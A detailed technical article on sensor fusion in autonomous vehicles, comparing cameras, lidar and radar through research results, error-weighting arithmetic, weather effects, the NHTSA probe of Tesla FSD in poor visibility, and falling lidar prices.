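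Shahriar and colleagues, who studied delays as a possible form of attack, found that late lidar data does much more damage than late camera data to detectors that combine the two. When the lidar data was one frame old, BEVFusion's average precision for cars on nuScenes fell from 88.8 to 30.5, compared with a 7.4% drop when the camera data was one frame old. On KITTI, a one-frame lidar delay cut the average precision of another fusion detector, MVXNet, from 84.1 to 9.7, while late camera images had almost no effect. Late camera data did more damage to a system that tracks cars from frame to frame, whose accuracy fell by 73% when the camera was three frames late.

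Much of the damage to detection probably comes from old data rather than from conflict between the sensors. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both sensors by one frame, so that they still agreed, BEVFusion's score for cars fell further, to 9.6. nuScenes has labels for two frames a second, so a one-frame delay is probably half a second, in which a car at 10 m/s moves 5 m. Any detector would fail with data that old unless it corrected for movement. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that real systems run at higher frame rates and might behave differently.

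### When one sensor fails

Some earlier fusion systems used lidar points to decide where to look in the images, so they detected nothing if the lidar failed. The other system named *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) has a camera branch that works without lidar. After training with simulated lidar faults, it beat earlier fusion systems by 15.7 to 28.9 mAP points when the lidar malfunctioned.

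Separate branches only partly solve the problem. Sadeghian and colleagues tested one version of BEVFusion with lidar points from only part of the car's surroundings. Its mAP fell from 67.9 to 46.4, and to 41.5 when they narrowed the lidar's view again. Although all six cameras still worked, 46.4 is slightly below BEVFormer's camera-only score in the paper's main comparison. The network relied on lidar for position and made poor use of the cameras where lidar data was missing.

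The usual remedy is to remove a sensor at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. Zoox trained its detector with zeros in place of the lidar, radar or camera features in 20% of examples. When tested without the camera, the detector lost about 5 points of recall on cars, 6 on cyclists and almost none on pedestrians. Fan and colleagues report much greater losses without lidar.

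Other designs estimate how much to trust each sensor at each moment. Sadeghian and colleagues trained a component to tell matching pairs of camera and lidar data from corrupted ones. It also outputs a confidence for each sensor, which sets that sensor's weight when the two are combined. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a detector that chooses how to combine the sensors based on the scene, which matters most in bad weather.

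Cao and colleagues object that engineers cannot inspect such learned weights before putting a car on the road. They built a map that assigns each sensor a reliability based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points, so that anyone can check it square by square. Adding the map to Liu's BEVFusion raised its score from 68.5 to 69.6, though about 0.3 points of that gain came from the extra training alone.

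### Musk's argument and Tesla's radar

Teslarati reported that in August 2025, Uber's chief executive recommended combining cameras, radar and lidar, and said that lidar now costs $500. Musk replied in a post, "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." He asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and said the ambiguity increases risk. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) reproduces the post.

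Musk also blamed sensor disagreement for Waymo's supposed inability to drive on highways, but Landymore points out in *Leaked DMs Show Elon Musk Blatantly Lying About Self-Driving Safety* that Waymo was already testing its cars there. Earlier that month, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reported that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, considered lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions".

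Musk's argument grew out of Tesla's experience with radar. Its cars carried a forward-facing radar until 2021, when the company began building them without one. Musk was already arguing that the car should trust vision when radar and vision disagreed. The technical reason, according to InsideEVs, was that the radar had poor vertical resolution and so had trouble with manhole covers and overpasses. Both return strong echoes and can look like stationary obstacles in the car's path, which makes the car brake unnecessarily.

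Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a conference in 2021 that the camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise", according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). In one of his examples, the car ahead braked hard and the radar lost track of it and found it again several times, so the Tesla braked unevenly. In another, the older system with radar detected a stationary vehicle at 110 m, while the new camera network was already slowing the car at 180 m.

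These examples compare a new camera network with an older system that used radar, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the radar. To measure that, Tesla would have had to test the new network with radar as well. It also kept using radar in development, to check the labels on its training videos and to find scenes where the camera and radar results differed.

The evidence after the change was mixed. Templeton (2022), in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, reports that many owners complained of more braking for nonexistent obstacles after Tesla removed the radar. These complaints are weak evidence, since people who notice a change are more likely to report it. Karpathy's other reasons for removing sensors were practical. Extra sensors need calibration, and the software must be updated when their parts change. This work costs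 money and takes engineers away from the cameras.

Kilian Weinberger of Cornell told IEEE Spectrum that Tesla's rationale was clear, though the magazine noted that relying on one kind of sensor was controversial. Musk objected to the radar available at the time. In private messages to Electrek in 2021, he wrote that vision combined with very high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed. Waymo now uses six imaging radars. Tesla's main complaint about its old radar does not apply to lidar, whose fine vertical resolution usually lets it tell an overpass from a stopped lorry.

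### Weighting two measurements

When two sensors measure the same distance, software doesn't have to pick one. It can take an average that gives the more precise sensor more weight. Suppose the estimates are *z*₁ and *z*₂ and their typical errors are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂. The best weights are proportional to 1/*σ*², the inverse of the variance:

*z* = (*z*₁/*σ*₁² + *z*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

The error *σ* of the combined estimate follows from

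1/*σ*² = 1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²

Adding a second sensor always increases the right-hand side. The combined error is therefore smaller than either sensor's own if the errors are unrelated, neither sensor is off in a consistent direction, and the software has accurate estimates of how large the errors are.

Suppose a radar with a typical error of 0.5 m measures a car's distance as 50 m, and a camera with a typical error of 1 m estimates 51 m. The radar gets four times the camera's weight, so the combined estimate is 50.2 m, with a typical error of 0.45 m. The camera may get more weight on the car's sideways position. If its direction is accurate to 0.1° and the radar's to 1°, their sideways errors at 50 m are 9 cm and 87 cm, and the camera gets almost all the weight. Lidar accurate to 5 cm gets about a thousand times the weight of KITTI's stereo cameras on distance at 50 m, where the cameras are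 off by about 1.6 m.

Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, makes this the main point of a reply to Musk, which Electrek quotes. He says that disagreement between the sensors isn't binary, that each sensor has a margin of error, and that fusion reduces it. He also points to Kalman filters, which repeat this weighting many times a second and treat the position predicted from earlier measurements as one more estimate.

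The method can mislead when the assumed errors are wrong. Suppose the radar's typical error is really 2 m, but the software still assumes 0.5 m. It gives the radar 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 1.6 m, worse than the camera's 1 m on its own. With the right weights, the error would be 0.9 m.

The sensors may also be measuring different objects. If the radar picks up a manhole cover at 20 m while the camera measures a car at 50 m, the weighted average puts an object at 26 m, where there is nothing. Software can catch this because the two measurements differ by 30 m, about 27 times the difference that their errors would normally produce. It should then treat them as two possible objects, but it still has to decide whether there is an obstacle at 20 m, and averaging can't settle that. This is the strongest version of Musk's question, and Husain's reply doesn't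 address it.

### Braking for one sensor or for two

A car could brake when either sensor reports an obstacle, or only when both do. The figures for misses come from Cao and colleagues' results for objects 10 to 30 m away. They did not count false alarms, so the last column of the table assumes 30 per 100,000 km for the camera and 20 for the lidar, and that the two sensors' false alarms have unrelated causes.

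| The car brakes when an obstacle is reported by | Objects missed | False alarms per 100,000 km (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| the camera | 42.5% | 30 |
| the lidar | 31.0% | 20 |
| either sensor | 19.7% | up to 50 |
| both sensors | 53.8% | almost none |

Under the "either" rule, a car brakes when at least one sensor reports an obstacle, so Musk is right that extra sensors can make it brake for nothing more often. The "both" rule requires the sensors to agree, which can make the car miss more obstacles. Neither rule gives both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms.

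The percentages come from single moments, so they are much higher than the share of obstacles a moving car would never notice. The two sensors also often miss the same objects. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 13% of these objects (42.5% of 31.0%), but both actually miss 19.7%. Distant and partly hidden objects are hard for both to detect, so multiplying the two failure rates makes a car with two sensors look safer than it is. False alarms can also share a cause, such as a cloud of spray.

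Instead of following either of these two rules, real software can keep a confidence for each possible object, raise it when a second sensor or the next scan supports it, and brake in proportion. Waiting for three more lidar scans at ten a second takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 8 m. The car could slow gently during that time and brake hard only if the new scans supported the detection. It would then lose only a little speed in a false alarm, but would need a few more metres to stop for a real obstacle.

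With Tesla's old radar, if the software ignored stationary echoes unless the camera confirmed them, the car would no longer brake for manhole covers. But the radar would then add nothing when the camera missed a stopped lorry, one of the situations in which a second sensor is most valuable.

### Fusion inside one network

A system like BEVFusion takes both sensors' features for each square of the map and outputs one set of boxes, so it never has to choose between separate camera and lidar detections. Its training includes many examples where the sensors disagree, along with the correct answer. It can learn, for instance, that a picture of a car on the side of a bus isn't a car when the lidar data shows only the bus's flat surface. Jesse Levinson, the co-founder of Zoox, made a similar case to Templeton. He agreed that more sensors bring more work and more noise, but said that a good team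 can extract the true signal even from contradictory data.

This answers Musk's argument only for the kinds of disagreement the network has learned from. Before training with late images, Zoox's detector found fewer pedestrians with the camera than without it, as Musk's argument predicts. After that training, late images did little harm, and the detector found more cars and cyclists with the camera than without it.

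One result from the same tests slightly favours Musk's position. Even when images arrived on time, adding the camera did not improve pedestrian detection. Recall was unchanged, and precision was 22.6% with the camera and 25.2% without it. Recall did improve for cars and cyclists. The tests used one detector at a single confidence setting, so they can't settle whether fusion really makes pedestrian detection worse, but they show that an extra sensor doesn't automatically improve every result.

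### What would settle the argument

The most direct test would train the same network several times, with cameras alone and with radar, lidar or both added, using the same driving data and the same computing power. It would then count each version's missed obstacles and needless braking per kilometre, including on drives with late data, shifted sensors and dirty lenses. If the versions with more sensors braked needlessly more often without missing fewer obstacles, Musk would be right. The planning test in *MOJITO*, which ran one planner with and without lidar, came closest to this design.

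Crash rates can't replace such a test because Tesla and Waymo differ in far more than their sensors, but the companies' own recordings could. Waymo and Zoox could replay their drives with the lidar data removed, and Tesla could replay drives from its lidar-equipped test cars with the lidar data added. They could also find every moment when the sensors disagreed enough to change what the car did, and work out afterwards which sensor was right. Tesla's engineers were already collecting disagreements between camera and radar in 2021. Counting how often each sensor was right would answer Musk's question for that radar, though not for lidar.

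## Darkness, glare, fog and the value of a second kind of sensor

Cao and colleagues counted the objects that cameras and lidar miss but left out lighting and weather, although bad visibility is the main reason for carrying a second kind of sensor. A camera needs enough light and enough difference in brightness between an object and its background, while a lidar needs part of its own pulse to come back. Radar waves are about 4 mm long, thousands of times longer than light waves, so radar has different weaknesses.

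### Night

After dark, a camera depends on street lamps and headlights. A surface twice as far from a headlight receives a quarter of the light. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that collects *N* of them on average varies by about √*N*, and a quarter of the light makes the picture twice as grainy relative to its brightness. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs movement. In a thirtieth of a second, a car crossing at 15 m/s moves half a metre, which at a distance of 20 m blurs its image by 18 pixels with KITTI's focal length.

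Dipped headlights typically light the road for about 60 m, less than the 69 m a car needs to stop from 100 km/h. Darkness does not weaken lidar, and a filter in front of its detector blocks most light at wavelengths other than the laser's. Hesai's AT128P has a range of 210 m for a surface that reflects 10% of the laser light. An echo weakens with the square of the distance, so the lidar would detect a coat that reflects 5% only up to about 148 m away.

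Lidar can also miss mirror-like surfaces. A polished black door or a wet road, seen at a shallow angle, reflects most of the pulse away from the car, so the lidar may record nothing there.

### Low sun

Each camera pixel can hold only a limited charge. Once sunlight fills it, the pixel gives its maximum reading and records no detail. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and brightens parts of the image that do not contain the sun.

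If a patch of road sends 400 photons to a pixel and a pedestrian's dark coat sends 200, the coat appears 50% darker than the road. If a veil of scattered light adds 20,000 photons to both, the readings become 20,400 and 20,200, and the coat appears only about 1% darker.

Sun glare affects lidar much less than it affects cameras because lidar's filter blocks most sunlight, though some infrared from the sun gets through and adds noise and false points. Sunlight has practically no effect on radar.

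### Fog

Fog scatters visible light and a lidar's infrared about equally, because its droplets are around a hundredth of a millimetre across, many times either wavelength. The share of light left after *d* metres is e^(−*αd*), where *α* measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a beam remains, so *α* is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres.

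In daylight, the contrast between a dark object and the bright fog behind it fades by the same factor. A lidar pulse travels out and back, so its factor is e^(−2*αd*). The table applies these formulas to an object 50 m away. The last column gives the distance at which a lidar with a clear-air range of 210 m would stop detecting a surface that reflects 10% of the light.

| Visibility | Contrast left for a camera at 50 m | Laser light left at 50 m | Lidar range, dark surface |
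|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100% | 210 m |
| 500 m | 74% | 55% | 109 m |
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | 72 m |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 49 m |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% | 32 m |

These are calculations, and real lidars differ in how weak an echo they can detect, but the results show that lidar helps little in thick fog. By day, a camera may detect a dark car farther away than a lidar can. At night the camera loses that advantage, because light from the headlights, like a lidar pulse, has to travel through the fog to the object and back, and nearby droplets reflect some of it into the lens.

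Droplets near a lidar also return echoes, which look like points on solid objects. A lidar that reports several echoes per pulse can help, since the last echo is more likely to come from a real object.

Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog almost unweakened. Unlike cameras and lidar, radar keeps nearly its full range in thick fog, though its picture is coarse.

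### Rain, snow and dirt

Radar's advantage shrinks in rain because raindrops are millimetres across, close to radar's wavelength. By standard engineering formulas, rain falling at 25 mm an hour cuts both an infrared beam and a radar wave to about a tenth of their power over a kilometre. A lidar's range for dark surfaces would fall from 210 m to about 150 m, and a radar's from 200 m to about 165 m. Radar loses less range because its echo from a car weakens with the fourth power of distance, so even a large loss of power shortens its range relatively little.

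Water on the car and the road often does more harm than water in the air. A drop on the lens distorts part of the image, and spray behind a lorry can hide the lorry from a camera and show up as a solid object in lidar data. Snowflakes are large enough to block individual laser beams and create false points. Snow on the ground hides the lane markings that cameras follow. Dry snow hardly weakens radar signals, but wet snow stuck to the bumper in front of the antenna can block them.

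If a film of dirt absorbs 30% of the light, a camera still gets 70% and can make up the loss by day with a longer exposure. A lidar's light crosses the film twice, on its way out and back, so 49% remains and the range for dark surfaces drops to 147 m. A thick speck is worse for a camera because it is too close to be in focus and so darkens or smears a whole patch of the image. The software then has to recognise that the patch is blocked and that the road there may not be empty.

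### Tests with degraded sensors

The 2025 study of weather-induced sensor occlusion in BEVFusion simulated blocked sensors on nuScenes. Moderate blockage of the cameras cut the camera-only detector's mAP from 35.6 to 20.9. The lidar-only detector's score fell sharply only under heavy blockage, from 64.7 to 34.1. For the detector using both sensors, blocking the cameras lowered the score from 68.5 to 65.7, while blocking the lidar lowered it to 50.1. Having a second sensor limited the damage, but mostly when the lidar was the one left unblocked.

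Those scores come from recordings. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, also tested a car driving on degraded data. They wrote software that alters sensor data in 72 ways, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar, including imitations of fog, snow and glare. They applied it first to recordings and then to the live data of a VW Passat driving itself on a public street with a 30 km/h limit. To imitate fog, rain and snow in lidar data, the software deletes points at random, more often at greater distances, and adds false points near the car.

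One camera-based network turned images directly into steering commands. Some image alterations that barely changed its output on recordings made the real car leave its lane or collide, probably because a small steering error on the road changes the next image, so errors can build up.

As the data got worse, the lidar system missed more objects but still located the remaining ones fairly accurately. The number it missed on recordings did not reliably predict whether the car drove badly. The camera and lidar systems did different jobs, so the test does not show which sensor is better. Further training on altered images made the camera network more robust in rain and glare, which supports the view that part of the weather problem is a shortage of suitable training data.

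### When both sensors miss the same thing

A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle fails to brake only if both miss it. In Cao and colleagues' results for objects 10 to 30 m away, both sensors missed 19.7% of them, well above the 13.2% expected if the two sensors' misses were unrelated.

A simple model fits these figures. Let a share *c* of objects be undetectable to both sensors for a common reason, and let all other misses be unrelated. With *a* and *b* as the two miss rates (42.5% for the camera and 31.0% for the lidar), the share that both miss is

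*c* + (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Setting this equal to 19.7% gives a *c* of 14.1%. In this model, nearly half of the lidar's misses have a cause that makes the camera miss too. Adding more cameras and lidars of the same kind would reduce only the remaining misses.

Weather can make sensors miss things at the same time, even when their misses are otherwise independent. The next table illustrates this with invented miss rates for a car that does 1% of its driving in fog. It assumes that the misses are independent within each kind of weather.

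| Sensors | Misses in clear air | Misses in fog | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 334 |
| Lidar | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 334 |
| Radar | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Camera and lidar | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Camera and radar | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6,700 |
| All three | 1 in 20,000,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |

In this example, one obstacle in 2,500 is missed by both the camera and the lidar, almost always in fog. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only one in about 112,000, because that calculation ignores their shared weakness in fog. The radar is far worse than the lidar on its own, but it is the better second sensor for the camera because fog does not affect it. The example ignores false alarms, and such a crude radar would probably produce many.

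Lidar would complement a camera much better in low sun than in fog. The value of a second sensor therefore depends on which conditions cause the crashes.

Software can also be the common cause of a miss. If one network processes the data from every sensor and was never trained on a lorry lying on its side, it may miss one even though the camera and lidar both recorded it clearly. If a tenth of one sensor's misses have a cause that also defeats the second sensor, adding the second can cut misses by at most a factor of ten, however good it is.

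Separate lidar software helps detect obstacles such as overturned lorries. The system that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested removes the ground points, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each. It needs no training examples of overturned lorries, but it could also draw a box around a cloud of spray.

In driver assistance, the driver is supposed to be the second sensor, but human eyes share some of the cameras' weaknesses. Low sun, for example, can blind both at the same time.

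### The American investigation of Tesla

In November 2023, several cars crashed on an Arizona highway because of blinding sun glare. A 71-year-old woman got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic, and a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit her at high speed. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes her death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms.

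The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 based on four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it closed this preliminary phase and began an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency drops a case or presses for a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first phase, reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

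NHTSA is investigating whether FSD fails to detect when its cameras are impaired, or fails to warn the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

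Tesla began developing an update to this detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal Arizona crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA's concern extends to the updated system, according to its opening summary for the new phase of the investigation. That phase covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and six more recent incidents. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, so NHTSA thinks the crash count may be too low.

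The nine crashes show that the human driver, as backup, can fail along with the cameras. NHTSA noted in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking travels 83 m in that time. The crashes do not show how often FSD fails in bad visibility, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in such conditions. Nor do they show that FSD does worse than people, since human drivers had already crashed in the same Arizona glare.

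The letter contains 24 requests. NHTSA asks for the maximum distance at which Tesla's system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If these figures became public, outsiders could check much of Tesla's case. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It quotes Tesla's public statement that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether it is accurate.

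NHTSA also asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That is a guess from the title, since the contents are not public.

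They may stay that way. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), sent in March, Tesla asked the agency to withhold marked parts of its answers about eight incidents. Tesla had until 12 August to respond to the July letter. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or an end to the investigation.

### Tesla's case for better images and lower speeds

Tesla's main technical reply is that it has improved the images. According to NHTSA's closing summary, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. Tesla uses the term to mean working from the camera's raw light readings instead of a finished picture.

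Raw sensor readings can preserve faint contrast that an ordinary picture loses. Suppose a pixel saturates at 50,000 photons, and a coat and the road differ by 200 photons on top of 20,000 photons of stray light. An ordinary picture with 256 evenly spaced brightness levels has about 195 photons per level, so the coat and the road differ by roughly one level. In a raw reading with 4,096 levels, they differ by about 16. Random variation is about 143 photons per pixel, but averaging over 100 pixels reduces it to about 14, which makes the coat clearly distinguishable. The benefit varies in practice because real image processors space their levels unevenly.

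Raw readings cannot recover detail once the pixels are full. If the sun fills the pixels showing the pedestrian, each one reads 50,000, however many brightness levels the camera can record. Raw readings also don't help with dust or fog, which block light from the object before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars and software versions have the feature and whether it would have helped in each crash.

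Tesla has also changed its cameras, but accounts of its April 2026 earnings call differ. Transport Topics reports that the company changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem. The finance site MarketBeat reports that Musk said Tesla changed the cameras "some months ago" and that the filings concern older vehicles. If MarketBeat's account is right, the older cars may still have the cameras that NHTSA is investigating.

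Musk argued more broadly, in messages to Electrek, that vision has become so good that radar lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. That could be true on average but wrong in glare, when the camera's signal collapses. Software that weights each sensor by its current error would then rely more on radar.

The other defence is to slow down, as people do in fog, which can make a short detection range safe. With a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, a car that can detect a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead can drive safely at up to 58 km/h. But the software needs an accurate estimate of that range. If its estimate is 80 m, it will allow 84 km/h, and the car will hit the stopped vehicle at about 64 km/h. NHTSA's question about detecting degraded vision is therefore very important to Tesla's defence, and a car without a supervising driver depends entirely on that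 detection.

A car that slows sharply whenever its camera image gets worse may surprise the traffic behind it. NHTSA has asked what Tesla has changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. *FSD v15恶劣天气控速更自然，实际靠谱不？*, an AI-generated article from the Chinese motoring account 用车成本课 (2026), reports that Tesla's November release notes for version 15 of FSD list better speed control in bad weather. It also reports that owners had complained of erratic speeds and sudden braking in rain and fog. Only early-access users had the new version at that point, and the article gives no test results.

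## What lidar costs, and which carmakers pay for it

The Cornell group worked on cameras partly because lidar was so expensive. In 2019, Yurong You and colleagues put the price of a 64-beam lidar at around $75,000, based on a 2018 market report, and that of a 4-beam unit, the Ibeo ScaLa, at $600. By the third quarter of 2026, Hesai's lidars sold for about $199 on average. At that price, cost is a much weaker reason to leave lidar out, and the remaining objections are mostly about the work an extra sensor creates.

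### Prices since 2018

Lidar makers publish their revenue and unit sales, which together give an average price. Hesai sold 729,673 lidars for $145.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to its results filing, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). RoboSense, its main Chinese rival, sold 719,200 lidars and earned 958 million yuan from products in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Both companies' averages include lidars for robots, such as lawnmowers, as well as for cars. A broker's note, *四季度实现首次盈利，机器人构筑第二增长曲线* (2026), gives RoboSense's prices for driver-assistance lidars alone in 2024 and 2025.

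| Period | Lidar | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| About 2018 | 64-beam unit | $75,000 |
| 2019 | 4-beam Ibeo ScaLa | $600 |
| 2024 | RoboSense, driver assistance | 2,600 yuan (about $360) |
| 2025 | RoboSense, driver assistance | 1,800 yuan (about $250) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Hesai, all units | 1,790 yuan (about $250) |
| First half of 2026 | RoboSense, all units | 1,332 yuan (about $196) |
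| Third quarter of 2026 | Hesai, all units | 1,334 yuan ($199) |

RoboSense's price has probably fallen further since. RoboSense (2026) reports total revenue of 672.7 million yuan and sales of 575,500 lidars for the third quarter. Even if all that revenue had come from lidars, the average price would be 1,169 yuan (about $174).

A 64-beam lidar like the one on the KITTI car scanned a full circle, while a forward-facing unit such as Hesai's AT128P covers 120°, so a car would need three to see all round. Three units at $199 would cost about $600, less than 1% of the old $75,000 price. The newer sensors are also denser. RoboSense's EMX, a common choice for driver assistance, has 192 laser channels and a range of 300 m, according to RoboSense's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*.

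### Why prices fell

Older lidars contained many separate lasers, detectors and circuits. RoboSense says this design is hard to mass-produce with more than 128 channels. Its newer "digital" lidars put the detectors and much of the processing on a chip, which allows more than 1,000 channels. Chips get cheaper with volume in a way that hand-aligned parts do not. Hesai combined several control functions in one in-house chip, which cut the cost of its main chips by about 40%, according to the investment analysts at Dolphin Research (*HSAI*, 2026).

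Makers have also reduced the number of moving parts. Many forward-facing units now keep the lasers still and sweep the beams with a small rotating mirror, instead of spinning like the KITTI lidar. Some short-range units, called fully solid-state, have no moving parts.

Making more lidars spreads the cost of designing chips and building factories over more units. In November 2026, RoboSense opened a line in Shenzhen that can make 500,000 lidars a year and needs six operators at final assembly.

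Lower production costs seem to have covered nearly all of RoboSense's price cut in 2025. Its gross margin on driver-assistance lidars, the share of the price left after production costs, rose from 13.4% to 19.1%. At the broker's prices, this means the cost of making one fell by about 800 yuan, from about 2,250 to 1,460, roughly as much as the price did.

Competition has mattered more in 2026. Dolphin Research reports that Hesai used to charge 10–20% more than its rivals, but stopped doing so to defend its market share as RoboSense's EMX caught up. Both companies have also built far more capacity than they use. RoboSense can make 4 million lidars a year, and Hesai planned to pass 4 million in 2026, but together they sold about 3.1 million in the first nine months.

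RoboSense's overall gross margin fell from 25.9% to 21.8% in the first half of 2026, which the company attributes to lower prices and more expensive materials, and it made a net loss of 160 million yuan. Some of its prices may therefore be too low to last. Hesai's prices are easier to sustain, since its lidar business made an operating profit of 145 million yuan in the third quarter. Dolphin Research expects Hesai's average price to fall by about 10% in 2027 and 5–10% a year after that, as prices of ordinary car parts do.

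### One forward unit or a full set

A car with driver assistance usually has one forward-facing lidar to detect stopped vehicles and other obstacles at long range, and relies on the driver to watch everything else. A robotaxi has no driver to notice a child beside the front wheel or a cyclist passing the door, so it also needs short-range lidars with a wide view. RoboSense sells robotaxi companies a long-range unit, the EM4, and a short-range one, the E1.

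Dolphin Research estimates that Hesai's standard forward lidar unit costs about $150, or about 800 yuan ($120) for large customers such as the Chinese carmakers BYD and Geely. The short-range unit costs about $100. The firm estimates that the lidar for a whole car costs about $200 for driver assistance and $350 for a basic Level 3 system, which drives itself in set conditions but can ask the driver to take over. A more capable Level 3 car, with a better long-range unit and several short-range ones, would need $500 to $1,000 worth of lidar. These estimates cover only one supplier, and lidar makers' filings don't break prices down by model.

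The best available figures for complete sensor sets are older. Contrary Research's *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* (2025), published by an investment firm, cites a 2024 estimate of $12,700 for the 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars in Waymo's fifth-generation system, and $400 for Tesla's cameras. Waymo's sixth generation has fewer than half as many cameras and one fewer lidar, so it probably costs less. But Waymo designs its own lidars and builds far fewer cars than a large carmaker, so it may not pay Chinese mass-market prices.

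### Cost per mile

According to the 2024 estimates, Waymo's sensors add $12,300 to the cost of each car. The table spreads that cost, and three others, over an assumed lifetime of 300,000 miles for a robotaxi and 150,000 miles for a privately owned car.

| Extra equipment | Cost | Robotaxi, per mile | Private car, per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 64-beam lidar, about 2018 | $75,000 | 25 cents | 50 cents |
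| Waymo's fifth-generation sensors instead of Tesla's, 2024 | $12,300 | 4.1 cents | 8.2 cents |
| Several lidars for a capable Level 3 car, 2026 | $1,000 | 0.33 cents | 0.67 cents |
| One forward lidar, 2026 | $200 | 0.07 cents | 0.13 cents |

The robotaxi's cost per mile is half as much because it drives twice as far, but the bigger difference is that its sensors can replace a paid driver. A taxi driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 20 mph costs $1 a mile. If sensors that cost an extra 4 cents a mile make it possible to do without the driver, the robotaxi company should pay for them. Even at the 2018 price, one lidar would cost a quarter as much per mile as the driver.

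A private owner who supervises driver-assistance software saves no wages, and pays for the sensors when buying the car rather than a few cents at a time out of fares. An extra $12,300 would raise the price of a $40,000 car by 31%, which would put off most buyers. Leaving out lidar was therefore a reasonable commercial decision for Tesla when the sensor cost thousands of dollars, whatever the effect on safety.

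A $200 lidar adds only 0.5% to the price of a $40,000 car, but a company that sells 1.5 million cars a year would spend $300 million a year fitting one to each. If it earned $2,000 on each car, the lidar would take a tenth of its profit unless it raised its prices. The lidar would pay for itself if it prevented one $100,000 crash for every 500 cars fitted with it. Most of that benefit would go to owners, insurers and other road users, so the carmaker has less reason to install it.

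### Costs beyond the part

Karpathy's practical objection to extra sensors was that the purchase price is only part of the cost. The rest comes from the supply chain, calibration, firmware (the software inside the sensor) and data:

- **Supply.** If a lidar supplier runs short, the assembly line may have to stop. In 2026, RoboSense reported that demand from AI had made components scarcer and more expensive.
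- **Calibration.** The factory has to align each lidar with the cameras, and a garage may have to do it again after a collision. One $200 repair visit would double the lifetime cost of a $200 lidar.
- **Firmware and new models.** RoboSense replaced much of its range with digital designs in 2025. Cars stay on the road for more than a decade, so a carmaker may have to support several generations of lidar at once, each with a different pattern of points.
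- **Data.** An AT128P records about 1.5 million points a second. At 16 bytes per point, that is about 88 gigabytes an hour before compression.

The usual reply is that a large company can spread the cost of much of this work over its whole fleet. If supporting lidar takes 200 engineers at $300,000 a year each, the team costs $60 million a year. For a carmaker that sells 1.5 million cars a year, that is $40 per car, or about 0.03 cents per mile over the car's life. Waymo's cars were driving only about 200 million miles a year in mid-2026, so the same team would cost Waymo about 30 cents a mile, seven times as much as the extra sensors.

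The price of a lidar sensor matters less for a robotaxi, which drives more miles, while the engineering cost matters less for a mass-market carmaker. Karpathy's argument therefore gives Tesla a weaker financial reason to avoid lidar than it would give a small company. Lidar suppliers also bear some of the engineering cost, because they develop the hardware and firmware for many carmakers at once.

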